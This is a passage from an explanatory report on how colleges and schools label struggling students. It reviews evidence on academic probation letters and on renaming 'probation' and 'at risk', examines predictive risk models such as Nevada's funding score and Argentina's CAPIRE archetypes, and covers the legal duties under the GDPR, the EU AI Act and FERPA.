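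Students who receive different invitations should attend separate sessions, because otherwise they would soon compare them. The researchers should record students' results as well as attendance, because a friendlier name might attract mostly students who would have passed anyway. That would raise attendance without helping those who are struggling.

### What a flag could tell a student

Suppose a model gives a student a 60 per cent chance of failing first-year chemistry. The college could tell the student that they are at risk. Or it could use the prediction privately, as advisers did at Kansas City, and tell the student that many people find chemistry hard and that there is a study group on Tuesdays. This message is true, and it gives the student a reason to go that has nothing to do with their ability.

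The gentler message is just as true for a student with a 10 per cent chance of failing, so students can't learn from it that they are likely to fail. Someone who is likely to fail may need to know before the deadline for withdrawing, or before they give up a paid shift to take the course. Without putting the student in a category, the college could say that they have missed two of the four lab reports and, if its records show this, that most students who do so fail unless they catch up. If a model picked the student out and they ask about it, staff should say so. Students at Macomb already resented predictions that they couldn't see.

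If a flag leads to a course, the message should always tell the student plainly whether the course is compulsory, what it costs, whether it counts towards the degree and how much later they are likely to graduate. It can do this without the words "at risk" or "remedial". The Midwestern colleges avoided stigmatising language, but they were wrong to leave out the consequences too.

The consequences of a flag matter at least as much as its wording. A false alarm that leads to a compulsory remedial course can set a capable student back a term, and in remedial reading it seems to have kept some students from finishing their degrees. A college should therefore want much stronger evidence before it uses a flag to keep a student out of a course. For example, when students passed the hard writing test but failed the easy reading test, the colleges already had a writing score that should have made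 them doubt the reading score.

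## Do gentler words for "probation" and "at risk" help?

Academic probation is a formal warning colleges give students whose average marks fall below a set minimum. Unlike an at-risk flag, it is based on marks the student has already earned, and it carries a threat, because the college can suspend or expel students who don't improve. It is still a useful guide to how students react to official bad news. Researchers have measured its effects at several universities, and some have randomly varied the letters that announce it.

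### How students respond to probation

Lindo, Sanders and Oreopoulos (2008), in *Ability, Gender, and Performance Standards*, used the records of 32,697 students at three campuses of a large Canadian university to compare those whose first-year averages were just below the cut-off for probation with those just above it. Those below the cut-off got a letter that explained why they were on probation, how to return to good standing and where to find help. If they didn't do well enough in their next term, the university would suspend them for a year.

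Probation made students 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more likely to leave after their first year, an increase of more than half. Those who came back raised their averages by about 0.2 grade points more than students who had narrowly avoided probation. Probation increased leaving more among students who had done well at high school, so this improvement isn't just because the weakest students had left. Men became more than twice as likely to leave, while women were no more likely to.

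Lindo and colleagues explain the mixed response with a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. A student can leave, come back and coast, or come back and work hard. Suppose coasting takes effort worth 10 points and brings a benefit of 40 points if it succeeds, while hard work takes 40 and brings 100. A student with a 45 per cent chance of success expects a net gain of 8 from coasting (0.45 × 40 − 10) and 5 from hard work (0.45 × 100 − 40), so they coast. A student with a 35 per cent chance also coasts, expecting a gain of 4 from coasting and a loss of 5 from hard work.

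A student on probation can't coast without being suspended, so the student with a 45 per cent chance now works hard and the one with a 35 per cent chance leaves.

In this model the weaker students give up, but at the Canadian university it was more often the stronger ones. Lindo and colleagues suggest that probation also changed what students believed about their own ability. If the student with a 45 per cent chance takes the letter as proof that their chance is only 35 per cent, they leave too, although hard work would have been worth it. The wording of a warning could therefore help by making the consequences of coasting clearer, or hurt by making success seem less likely than it is.

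Probation had no clear effect on graduation overall, but the estimates were imprecise. Among students with above-average high school grades, it lowered the chance of graduating within six years by 20 percentage points.

Studies elsewhere disagree about whether probation harms students and, if so, which ones. *The Disparate Long-run Impacts of Academic Probation* (Canaan, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) cites two American studies in which probation raised later grades without making students drop out, and one from Texas in which it made women, but not men, more likely to drop out. At the selective Californian university examined in the paper, probation lowered low-income students' six-year graduation rate by 21.7 percentage points and their earnings around age 30 by 38 per cent, but had little effect on high-income students. Only about 15 per cent of students there qualified for federal grants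 for poorer students, so the estimates for low-income students probably depend on a small group and may overstate the harm.

Combining probation with help seems to change its effect on students. *The Disparate Impacts of Academic Probation* (2026) reports similar harm to low-income students at a large Californian public university, but finds that the harm disappeared under a version of the policy that included coaching. At the U.S. Air Force Academy, where students on probation have compulsory study time, Albert and Wozny's *The Impact of Academic Probation* (2024) found that probation improved performance without causing more students to leave.

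### A kinder letter

The psychologist Shannon Brady and her colleagues thought part of the harm came from the way colleges announce probation. The College Transition Collaborative's *Academic Probation and the Role of Notification Letters* (2018) describes a study in which Brady's team asked administrators at 235 institutions what probation was for, then showed students the letters those institutions sent. Administrators wanted to show concern and connect students with help, but students didn't get that impression from the letters. They thought colleges might be trying to punish them or pick out those who couldn't succeed, neither of which administrators said they intended.

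Brady and colleagues developed what they call a "psychologically attuned" letter. It follows four principles:

- describe probation as a process of learning and not as a label
- tell students that difficulties are common
- mention specific reasons for them that don't reflect badly on the student
- offer hope of returning to good standing

A page of stories by earlier students who had been on probation comes with it.

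An ordinary letter might read: "Your average for the autumn term was 1.8. You have been placed on academic probation. Failure to achieve an average of 2.0 by the end of the spring term may result in dismissal."

An attuned version might read: "Your average for the autumn term was 1.8, and you need 2.0 to be in good standing, so you are now on academic probation. Students go on probation for many reasons, such as illness, long hours at work or a course that was harder than they expected. Most of last year's group returned to good standing, and an adviser can help you plan how to do the same. If your average is still below 2.0 at the end of the spring term, the university may dismiss you. Please book a meeting by 20 January."

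The attuned version still contains the deadline, the threat and the word "probation". A college should include the sentence about last year's group only if it is true.

At a selective private university, researchers randomly sent students who had just gone on probation either the university's old letter or an attuned one. The College Transition Collaborative reports that students who got the attuned letter were more likely to contact an adviser soon afterwards (p = 0.06, just short of statistical significance) and to be enrolled a year later (p = 0.04). *Revising the Letter*, a 2016 conference abstract, reports that fewer of them had moved to a more serious academic status.

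Waltenbury, Brady and colleagues (2018) report in *Academic Probation* that the difference in enrolment was more than 30 percentage points and came mainly from one year's students. It is hard to believe that a letter could have so large an effect. In Canada, probation itself raised the proportion of students leaving by less than 3 points, so a better letter there could not have prevented much harm. If the 30-point difference and the p-value of 0.04 come from the same comparison, the results are compatible with a gain of anywhere from about 2 points to nearly 60. The attuned letter may well have helped, but the trial gives little idea of how much.

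### The two Mohawk College reports

Each winter, about 3,000 students at Mohawk College, a community college in Ontario, fall short of good standing. They make up nearly 30 per cent of its students. The college began sending attuned letters in 2017, and Waltenbury and colleagues compared students' records before and after the change. The proportion who returned or graduated the following term rose only from 73 to 74 per cent, but average marks in that term rose from 54.6 to 60.4 per cent.

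A rise of nearly 6 points would matter to many of these students, because Mohawk requires an average of 60 per cent for good standing. But the college sent the new letter to everyone from 2017, so the study compares students from different years. Easier marking or a stronger intake could also explain the rise, and Waltenbury and colleagues do not claim that the letter caused it.

The researchers also surveyed students who had already received one of the college's warnings. The attuned letter made these students expect to feel more hopeful and better supported, but no less ashamed. The researchers thought Mohawk's old letter was already kinder than most, which would have left less room for improvement.

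For the second report, *Academic Probation*, Brady, Fricker and colleagues (2019) asked students at Mohawk and three other institutions to imagine receiving each letter. They analysed answers from 892 students, who each read both letters in random order and rated their likely reactions from 1 to 7. The table gives the average rating for the standard letter, then for the attuned letter.

| | Ashamed | Hopeful | Would talk to an adviser or teacher | Would consider dropping out |
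|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohawk College | 4.6 → 4.0 | 3.5 → 4.5 | 5.3 → 5.6 | 3.2 → 2.4 |
| Lambton College | 4.6 → 3.9 | 3.8 → 4.6 | 5.0 → 5.4 | 3.4 → 2.6 |
| University of Waterloo | 5.3 → 4.6 | 3.1 → 4.5 | 5.4 → 5.8 | 3.2 → 2.7 |
| Wake Forest University | 5.1 → 4.7 | 3.1 → 4.5 | 5.5 → 6.2 | 2.7 → 2.3 |

All of these differences are statistically significant and very similar across two community colleges and two universities. Students preferred the attuned letter. It raised hope more than it reduced shame, which stayed around the middle of the scale or above.

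It is harder to know whether students would act on these feelings. Only 3 per cent of the Wake Forest students had ever been on probation, so most were guessing how they would react. They also read the two letters one after the other, which makes the difference obvious, whereas a real student gets only one. Even with the standard letter, they rated themselves quite likely to see an adviser, but many students who are actually on probation avoid doing so.

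### A sterner letter

In an experiment published in 2020, William Yeaton and Brian Moss took the opposite tone. They sent students on probation at a large Midwestern college a strongly worded warning by certified mail, which someone in the household has to sign for. The following term, these students averaged 0.36 grade points higher than similar students who didn't get the letter, and the warning did not seem to discourage anyone from re-enrolling.

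A follow-up experiment at a Midwestern community college tested whether the words or the certified mail had made the difference. The researchers randomly assigned 500 students who were on probation for the first time to five groups. One group got the college's usual short notice by email. Two got the same notice on paper, one by regular mail and the other by certified mail. The last two got a longer letter, sent the same two ways. The longer letter included a diagram of the steps leading to dismissal and examples of how poor marks could affect the rest of a student's life. It also listed places to get help and suggested that students put the letter up where they would see it.

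Sending the usual short notice on paper instead of by email made almost no difference. Compared with the emailed notice, the longer letter raised the next term's average by 0.35 grade points when sent by regular mail and by 0.48 when sent by certified mail. About 57 per cent of students who got the longer letter reached the 2.0 they needed, compared with 46 and 51 per cent in the two groups that got the short notice on paper, but that difference could have been due to chance.

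These averages leave out students who transferred, dropped out or withdrew from their classes, so a letter that frightened weak students away could have seemed to raise marks. There is no sign of this, since the college lost about 10 per cent of the students who got the longer, sterner letter and 18 per cent of those who got the usual email. However, the experiment excluded students with averages below 1.0 and those who had not already registered for the next term, and these students may have been the most likely to give up.

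The stern and attuned letters are more alike than they sound. Both replaced a brief, impersonal notice with a fuller explanation, and both pointed students to help. In the model of the coasting student, the stern letter makes it clearer that coasting will end in dismissal, while the attuned letter is meant to keep students from underestimating their chances, but one letter could easily do both.

The results do not show which tone is better. Brady and colleagues' trial was at a selective private university, and its main result was whether students stayed enrolled. The stern letters went to students at less selective colleges, where the main result was the next term's marks. A warning may shake a student at a selective university who has never failed before more than a part-time student who fits one or two courses around a job. A fair comparison would randomly assign students at the same college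 to get one letter or the other, then record their marks and enrolment for at least a year.

In *Academic Standing, Probation, and Recovery at Sonoma State University*, Andersen and Jolly (2025) registered a trial in which half of the students on probation at the California university would get a letter with attuned language and clearer information about how to recover. The trial was due to finish in December 2025, but its registry entry lists no results.

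Even complete results would not show whether any effect came from the letter's tone or its information, because the letter changes both. The researchers also expected only 150 to 250 students on probation in each group. If about 10 per cent would normally drop out, a simple comparison of two groups of 200 would be likely to detect a difference only if it was at least about 8 percentage points. That is three times the whole effect of probation on leaving in Canada.

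### Messages that show someone has noticed

Both kinds of letter may have worked because students work harder when they think somebody is paying attention to them. Asim, Jain and Khandelwal found some support for this in *Personalized Teacher Attention and Student Achievement*, an experiment with 1,537 pupils aged about 6 to 15 at private schools in Pakistan. Every maths teacher wrote down two targets for each pupil, one high and one very high. The researchers then randomly chose which classes would get a private message on the teacher's behalf. Some messages gave only the pupil's past maths results, while others added one of the two targets. The teachers didn't know who received what, so they could not treat those pupils differently.

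Messages with a target raised maths scores by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 58th percentile. Messages with only past results raised them by 0.18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The weakest pupils gained the most. Pupils said they took both kinds of message as a sign of their teacher's attention.

Pupils who got the very high target also improved more than those who got the high one, and each extra 10 percentage points between a pupil's past score and their target added about 2 points to their later score. The average effect had disappeared a year to 18 months later, but pupils whose targets had been far above their earlier scores were still doing better.

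In this experiment, a plain report of a low score seems to have motivated pupils without any reassuring language. But the pupils came from fairly well-off families and were in classes of about 20. The experiment also compared high expectations with higher ones, so it can't show how pupils would react to being told they were likely to fail.

*How You Say It Matters*, a guide from the think tank New America, covers messages based on such forecasts. It opens with a student who works several jobs and has done badly in the first exams of term despite studying in groups and going to office hours. An alert telling this student to study harder would be useless and rather insulting, since the problem is time and money. An attuned letter, which lists ordinary reasons for difficulty, would at least make it easier for the student to say so.

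### From "probation" to "notice"

In the letter experiments, students were on "probation" whatever the tone of the letter. A growing number of colleges have instead changed the word. California State University, Fullerton, began using "academic notice" in spring 2022. More than 14 of the California State campuses have changed their terms, according to Cal Poly Pomona's *Academic Standing Statuses Renamed to Support Student Success* (2025). A regulation for the state's community colleges goes further, replacing "probation" with "notice" and "dismissal" with "pause", and calling a student's return a "restart" (*Regulatory Revisions to Academic and Progress Probation and Dismissal*).

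The case for the change at Fullerton began with Delilah La Pietra, a first-year student who was frightened when she was put on probation. She surveyed 107 other students on probation, and 93 per cent said the phrase "academic probation" scared them. Boretz, Scissum Gunn and La Pietra (2021), in *Toward a Racially and Culturally Sensitive Renaming of "Academic Probation"*, added that the word "probation" reminds people of the criminal justice system, particularly students of colour. Hispanic students made up 44 per cent of the university but 68 per cent of those with averages below 2.0, so any harm from the word would affect them disproportionately.

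The survey is good evidence that students disliked being on probation, but weak evidence about the effect of the word itself. La Pietra didn't ask a similar group how they felt about "academic notice", and students who might be expelled have reason to be scared whatever the college calls their status. Boretz and colleagues also report that 93 per cent of the students on probation that term returned to good standing, which they call typical of recent years. If the word discouraged students, most of them still returned to good standing. Fullerton already required first-year students on probation to attend a workshop, where staff avoided the word and talked about their own setbacks.

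Only the name changed. Steele (2022) writes in *A Positive Change for a Negative Label* that being on notice "still means the same thing institutionally". The California State University, Stanislaus resolution *Change "Academic Probation" to "Academic Notice"* also describes no substantive change in policy. This would have made the effect of the wording unusually easy to test, but these campuses changed it for everyone, so no students remained under the old name for comparison.

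Piedmont Exedra's *Is academic probation working at California's colleges?* reports that retention among Fullerton's students "on notice" rose by 4 per cent in the first year of a new course called RESET. Staff designed the course to make the experience less frightening, and it includes videos or other contributions from students who have been through the programme. Any gain could have come from the course, the new word "notice", or a better year for students generally.

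A university could test whether gentler wording helps by sending otherwise identical letters, half saying "academic probation" and half saying "academic notice". If 85 per cent of students normally return the next term, researchers would need about 1,400 students for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 90 per cent. Fullerton puts about 2,000 students on notice at the end of each term, so it could have run this test with one term's students. Smaller benefits would take longer to detect, but even these would be worth having if changing the word costs almost nothing.

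Nobody appears to have published such a trial. The attuned letter has been tested in one trial with real students and the stern letter in two, while "notice", "pause" and "restart" have been adopted but apparently not tested. The lack of a trial is no reason to go back to "probation", which few people seem to like, but it does mean that a college shouldn't count the new word as its response to struggling students.

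### From "at risk" to "at promise"

California made a similar change in 2019, when it passed a law replacing "at-risk" with "at-promise" in parts of its education and penal codes. Supporters wanted the state to describe young people by their potential, an idea some education researchers had promoted since the 1990s. The law did not change who qualified for the programmes concerned.

"At promise" is kinder than "at risk" but much less clear. A school can say what a student is at risk of, such as not graduating. But every child has promise, so "at promise" makes sense as the name of a group only to someone who already knows that it means "at risk".

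Ivory Toldson, a professor of counselling psychology at Howard University, prefers to describe a child's circumstances rather than label the child. A school following this advice would replace "at-risk students" with "students who have changed schools twice this year" or "students whose algebra class has had no permanent teacher since October". These phrases place the problem in the students' circumstances, which addresses the main complaint against deficit language. They also give staff some idea of what to do, as the separate ratings for attendance and behaviour did in Wisconsin.

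Naming the circumstance is harder when the label comes from a statistical model. A score may combine dozens of records, none of which explains much alone, and a circumstance that predicts dropout doesn't necessarily cause it. If a school describes a student as "at risk because of absences", staff may spend months on attendance when the student is missing school because of bullying. The school could more accurately say that the student has missed 14 days and that nobody yet knows why.

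A British dispute in 2026 involved a much longer forecast. People disagreed about whether to identify children at age five as at risk of later being out of education, employment and training. The dispute arose around the former minister Alan Milburn's review of young people in that position. A child would have the label for more than a decade before anyone could tell whether the forecast was right, and several teachers might see it in that time.

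Early help may still be a good idea, but a teacher can only act on a five-year-old's present difficulties, such as speaking very little or often being away. Describing those difficulties would justify the same help without making a prediction about the child's adult life, such as their employment. The description would also be easy to correct, because the teacher can see when the child starts talking more.

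### What a new word can't do

A common objection to all these changes is that a new word soon takes on the meaning of the old one. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls this the "euphemism treadmill". If everyone knows that students on "notice" have failing averages, "notice" will eventually sound as bad as "probation".

"Probation" itself began as a gentle option, as Boretz and colleagues recount. In 1841 John Augustus, a temperance campaigner in Boston, persuaded a court to let him take charge of a drunkard who would otherwise have gone to jail, and the man came back sober three weeks later. The word then suggested a second chance, but it now reminds many students of police and prisons, even though colleges use it in the same basic sense of a trial period.

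This objection is only partly convincing. Even if "notice" acquires a stigma in twenty years, students may be better off in the meantime, and a word with no connection to crime may never become quite as unpleasant as "probation". But the stigma will probably return sooner if only the name changes, because students will learn what "notice" means from what happens to people who get one.

Vague words can also hide urgency. A student told in May that their studies are on "pause" might assume they can start again in September, whereas one who has been "dismissed" knows they need to do something. California's community colleges still have a reinstatement process for students who want to return. Students similarly misunderstood remedial courses with ordinary-sounding names, not realising that the courses earned no credit.

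Colleges can be both kind and clear. Mohawk sent its attuned letters even to students on "compulsory withdrawal", a term that is hard to misunderstand. The students who improved most in the Midwestern experiment had a diagram showing exactly how they could be dismissed. A college that prefers "pause" could use it in the heading, as long as the first paragraph tells students that they can't enrol next term and explains how to apply to return.

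### When "at risk" decides who gets money

"At risk" is often a legal category as well as a description, and schools may receive money for each student in it. A legislature that deleted the term without replacing it could also end that funding. California avoided this by substituting a new term. Nevada kept the term but changed its definition, which had much larger consequences than California's change of wording.

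Nevada gives schools extra funding for at-risk students. It used to count students whose family income was low enough for free or reduced-price school lunches. In 2023 it switched to a score from Infinite Campus, the company that runs the state's student records system. The company's machine learning model uses attendance, marks, behaviour and many other factors to estimate how likely each student is to graduate. After the switch, only students with low scores counted as at risk. The number classed as at risk fell from more than 270,000 to fewer than 65,000.

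Those 200,000 students were no richer than before. The definition of risk had changed from poverty to the chance of not graduating, with poverty as one possible sign of it. A reasonable argument for the narrower definition is that a state with limited money can give more to each student who counts. If a state divided $200 million equally among its at-risk students, schools would receive about $740 per student if there were 270,000 of them, and about $3,080 if there were 65,000.

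But the change also moves money between schools. In this invented example, both schools are in that state:

| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income students | 400 | 100 |
| Students with low graduation scores | 60 | 50 |
| Funding if low income counts as at risk | $296,000 | $74,000 |
| Funding if a low score counts as at risk | $185,000 | $154,000 |

School A loses more than $110,000 and School B gains about $80,000. School A may have few students with low scores because its poorer students never needed much help, in which case the money is better spent at School B. Or the tutors it hired with the money may have kept those students on track. The scores look the same either way, for the same reason that a successful early warning system can make its own forecasts look wrong. If School A then has to let the tutors go, it will get the money back only after enough of its students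 fall behind.

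## Can help be directed without labelling individuals?

Nevada used students' individual scores to decide which schools got extra money. A state could instead choose schools without scoring any student. School or college staff could offer help to everyone, look at specific problems rather than risk levels, or avoid telling students their risk category.

| Approach | Who gets a label | Who may be missed | Main cost | Evidence |
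|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help whole schools | The school | Struggling students in good schools | Help for many who would have managed anyway | Comparison of forecasts, no trial |
| Offer help to everyone | Nobody in public | Students who don't come | Enough places for all who do | Mostly weak comparisons, one trial of encouragement |
| Show staff a specific problem | The missed work or unpaid bill | Students whose problems leave no record | Up-to-date records and many alerts | Expert opinion and studies without comparison groups |
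| Hide the category from the student | The student, but only staff know | Anyone the forecast misses | Little | No direct test |

### Helping schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues, who evaluated Wisconsin's early warning system, also asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained two models on data from about 160,000 eighth-graders. One used all the available data, including each student's own records, while the other used only facts about the student's surroundings, such as the school's average maths score and the district's median income, so classmates got the same score. They then used each model to pick the 11 per cent most at risk of about 40,000 other students.

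Of the students the full model picked, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those the school-based model picked. The students picked using individual scores were therefore at greater risk, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters when deciding whom to help. A programme that adds 5 percentage points to a student's chance of graduating could have its full effect on anyone whose chance is below 95 per cent, and both groups are well below that on average. Each model picks 110 of every 1,000 students in the state, and helping either group would produce five or six extra graduates.

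This assumes that help adds the same number of points whatever a student's risk. If it instead prevents one failure in five, using individual scores prevents more failures. About 43 of the 110 students selected using individual scores would fail without help, compared with 35 of those selected using the school-based model, so the programme would prevent about nine failures instead of seven. But the students selected using the school-based model had better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues think these students may respond better to help because they are closer to graduating.

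School-based targeting works in Wisconsin because rich and poor students mostly live in different districts. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10 per cent of the students who leave without a diploma, and over 90 per cent of students in those schools qualify for free or cheaper lunches. If every school had the same mix of students, facts about schools would be little help in identifying who was at risk. Perdomo and colleagues think their result may hold in similar states such as Minnesota and Illinois, but warn against applying it to places like New York City.

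The approach can miss a struggling student in a good school. About 10 per cent of the students in the test had less than a 90 per cent chance of graduating, according to the full model, but were not picked by the school-based model. That is nearly as many students as it did pick. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend better-resourced schools, where staff are more likely to have time for them. This is probably true, but someone still has to notice that the student is struggling.

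School-based targeting is cheaper to run because it doesn't require detailed records on every child. It can also fund measures that flagging individual pupils could not, such as smaller classes. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Markup that using aggregate data, where it is good enough for the purpose, helps schools protect privacy and civil rights and keep their systems fair.

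But a school that gets money for one mentor must still decide which students the mentor will see, so the problem of labelling returns. The approach therefore suits help that reaches everyone in the school. The school may also get a bad reputation, which could put off teachers and families. Perdomo and colleagues compared forecasts rather than programmes, so their study can't show how much schoolwide help would raise graduation rates.

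### Offering help to everyone

*Using Machine Learning to Identify the Most At-Risk Students in Physics Classes* (Yang, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) proposes that colleges open extra tutoring to every student and use risk scores only to encourage those most at risk to come. Supplemental Instruction takes a similar approach by targeting hard courses instead of weak students.

Their main reason is that the forecasts miss too many people. In the records of 7,184 physics students at one American university, 12 per cent got a D or an F or withdrew. With its standard settings, the model identified only 16 per cent of these students. When the researchers lowered the threshold, it identified 43 per cent, and 44 per cent of its flags were correct. In a course of 1,000 students, the model with the lower threshold would flag about 115, of whom 51 would do badly. It would miss another 67 who would do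 badly, and they would get no tutoring if the college reserved it for flagged students.

Forecasts improve as the term goes on. In a smaller set of more recent classes, a model that included test results up to the eighth week identified 68 per cent of the students who did badly. By then, these students had much less time to catch up.

When the tutoring is open to all, false alarms do little harm, so the college can set a low threshold and encourage many students. In a randomised trial by Herodotou and colleagues, a motivational message or call led more students to stay, which suggests that encouragement can work.

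An open offer still misses students who don't respond, and they may include those who most need help. If 300 students want 100 places, the most confident may take them first. A college could hold back some places until the second week for students it has privately encouraged to sign up, or pay for more tutors.

Yang and colleagues also suggest sending more experienced teaching assistants to laboratory classes whose students have a low average chance of success. This applies the idea of helping whole schools to individual classes. Nobody has to sign up, and the teaching assistant doesn't need to know any student's score. The researchers didn't test whether their proposals improved results.

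### Showing staff a problem instead of a risk level

*Lost in Translation* (2022) reports interviews with 15 education experts about published papers that applied machine learning to education. One, an associate professor, compared telling a student "You're in the 10th percentile for something" with saying that staff are worried because the student has been absent a lot. The second message gives the student something to act on.

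A dashboard could do the same for staff. An adviser would see "two lab reports missing" or "$300 of fees unpaid; registration closes on Friday" instead of "high risk". The adviser would know what to ask about, and the student could say whether the information was right. The alert would disappear once the student handed in the reports or paid the bill. A teacher might still decide that a student with missing work is lazy, but the alert wouldn't contain a judgment of the student's ability or a prediction about their future.

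Some students have problems that don't appear in the records, such as a sick parent. Others have several small problems, none serious enough to trigger an alert. Risk scores detect such combinations better than alerts do, so a college might use a score privately to decide which alerts to send first. But staff who knew this would soon treat the students at the top of the list as the high-risk group.

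Advisers can also get too many alerts. An adviser with 300 students who each miss two deadlines a term would get 600 alerts a term, and would probably stop reading them. The college would have to set thresholds here too, for example by sending an alert only after a second missed deadline in the same course.

The evidence for this approach is thin. Dai and colleagues' emails at Monash University were similar, but their study had no comparison group. *Lost in Translation* reports expert opinion from interviews. The researchers found the experts through their own professional networks and didn't test the two messages on students.

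### Keeping the category from the student

Paz (2025), in *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer for Student Analytics*, describes CAPIRE, a framework developed at a public university in Argentina. It groups engineering students by their background and their first year and a half of study. Paz calls the groups "archetypes" and gives them names such as "early structural crisis". In the records of 1,343 students, Paz found 13 archetypes, but about 37 per cent of the students didn't fit any.

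Advisers can see a student's archetype and overrule it, but they don't tell the student what it is. Instead, they offer help with a particular difficulty, such as mathematics. The university is also supposed to update the archetypes periodically so that a student's label can change. Paz intends these rules to reduce stigma and self-fulfilling prophecies.

Keeping risk flags from students could prevent some self-stigma, although students who are unexpectedly offered help may guess that they were flagged. It might also avoid the rise in withdrawals that Jayaprakash and colleagues found when colleges warned students directly. An assistant professor interviewed for *Lost in Translation* thought the odds were "phenomenally low" that showing at-risk students their chance of failure would help them.

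But hiding the label from students does not change what staff expect of them. Another interviewee feared that a teacher who saw a poor forecast might give their limited time to other students. Paz reports that advisers and department heads recognised the archetypes as categories they already used informally, such as "chronic repeaters", and sees this as a reason staff trust the system. It could also mean that the system makes their existing stereotypes seem statistically justified.

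Students also can't correct a mistake they don't know about. If a student changes university and their earlier marks never reach the new one, the model may treat them as having passed nothing. The student is the person most likely to spot that error. They may also know that a bad term in their record was due to an illness that is now over.

Secrecy can also damage trust, as it did among the Wisconsin students who learned about their state's system from a reporter. An expert interviewed for *Lost in Translation*, who directs a university data project, wouldn't want to show students a ranking by risk, but he also wouldn't want to tell them, "we have it but we're not going to tell you".

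A reasonable middle course would be for a college to tell all its students that the system exists, which records it uses and who sees the results. Any student who asked could then see their own score with an adviser, who would explain, for instance, that 70 per cent of students with that score pass. Students who would rather not know wouldn't be shown a warning. The main weakness is that confident students are more likely to ask, so the college would still have to look for errors in the scores itself.

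### What the law requires

Total secrecy may not be legal in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them, and to correct mistakes. A category a model has inferred about a student will normally count as personal data. A European university that copied CAPIRE would therefore usually have to reveal the category to a student who asked. Argentina has had a broadly similar right of access since 2000.

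The GDPR also restricts significant decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A student could make the same argument about a college whose advisers nearly always follow the risk score when deciding who may take a course.

The right to correct data is less useful against the forecast itself. A student can prove they were in school on a day the register marked them absent, but they cannot prove that their forecast was wrong. A useful right to challenge a flag must therefore also cover what staff do in response to it.

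The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. In education, these include systems that decide who gets a place, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. The list doesn't name dropout prediction. A system that places students in remedial courses would probably be covered, but one that only suggests whom an adviser should phone might not be.

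Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of their data, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Schools and colleges that use such a system must monitor how it performs, tell students when it helps to make decisions about them and give trained staff the authority to oversee it. Public institutions must also assess its likely effects on people's rights before using it. If a decision made with the system's help significantly affects a student, the student can ask for an explanation of the part the system played.

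These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties on risk management, data and human oversight did not change, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the reform as mostly a way to buy time.

Colleges should be careful about repurposing systems they buy. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an organisation can take on the supplier's duties if it repurposes a system for a high-risk use. A college might do this by using a timetabling tool to decide who may take calculus.

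American students have fewer protections. FERPA, a federal privacy law, lets college students and the parents of schoolchildren inspect educational records and ask for corrections. *Ethical Oversight of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (Kane and Davis, 2026) considers the law inadequate for modern predictive systems. Civil rights law may also protect students. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told The Markup that governments must narrowly tailor any use of race to a compelling purpose. Preventing dropout is such a purpose, but a state would struggle to defend using race in a system that doesn't prevent dropout.

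### A university that assessed its own system

Kane and Davis describe how Washington State University set up a committee to oversee a model that predicts which new students will leave in their first year. The university called it a "student support model" because it thought "risk" was deficit language. Under the new name, a high score still meant that a student might leave, and advisers could still see that.

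An earlier tool scored students in every year together. Because students close to graduating appeared to be at much lower risk than those who had just arrived, it flagged nearly all the new first-year students. The university avoided this in the new model by scoring new students separately, with different versions for each campus and for transfer students.

The committee began meeting in October 2022, the year after the university introduced the model. Its 13 original members included advisers, admissions staff and specialists in student support. They considered using several new kinds of data, but for privacy reasons ruled out records of when students swiped their cards to enter university housing.

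The committee later voted on how well the project was doing. Kane and Davis, who chaired it, abstained along with the model's developer, which left seven voters.

| | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the project is available to students and staff | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| The project has proper scrutiny | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The project is fair | 3 | 3 | 1 |

To Kane and Davis's surprise, committee members worried less about the model's accuracy than about how staff would interpret the scores and how little students knew about them. The committee recommended a website explaining the system, better training for advisers and a way for students to give their views. The university had still not involved students in the process when Kane and Davis wrote their article. Staff also remained divided over whether to show students their scores. Some thought this could start a useful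 conversation about workload, while others feared that students would blame themselves. The university may pilot the idea.

Advisers had a more practical complaint, that they could do nothing about some of the reasons the dashboard listed for each score, such as the characteristics of a student's high school. The university is now testing a version that predicts whether a student will fail a course in their first term. It also shows when a student has taken on unusually hard courses for someone with their record. An adviser can respond to that by suggesting tutoring or a lighter load.

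Few institutions publish votes this critical of their own systems, and the committee seems to have asked the right questions. But Kane and Davis report no evidence that the model kept more students enrolled or that the committee made it less harmful. They also acknowledge that the university has no clear way to direct students to help beyond their advisers and teachers.

### Safeguards a school could adopt

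A school could make every flag expire at the end of term unless new records justify renewing it. Updating the scores isn't enough, because a model that still uses last year's marks may keep flagging a student who has since recovered. Expired flags should disappear from the dashboard, though the school could keep an anonymous copy to evaluate the system.

The school should also limit who sees the flags. Ekowo and Palmer (2017), in *Predictive Analytics in Higher Education*, suggest that advisers could see forecasts for their own students, teachers could see only what they need to help their classes, and senior managers could see only figures that don't identify anyone. The school could also wait a few weeks before showing teachers any flags, since Raudenbush found that false information influenced teachers most when they hardly knew their pupils. A counsellor could arrange help in the meantime.

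Staff who do see flags need guidance on what to say. Kane and Davis cite an Australian university where most messages prompted by an early warning system improved retention, but some staff sent emails threatening students with failure, which the students found very demotivating. An agreed template would have prevented the worst of these emails.

Students need a named person to contact about errors and a deadline for a reply, perhaps ten school days. That person should be able to fix the record, add an explanation such as a past illness, and remove the flag. They should also tell everyone who saw the flag that it was wrong, because deleting it doesn't make teachers forget it.

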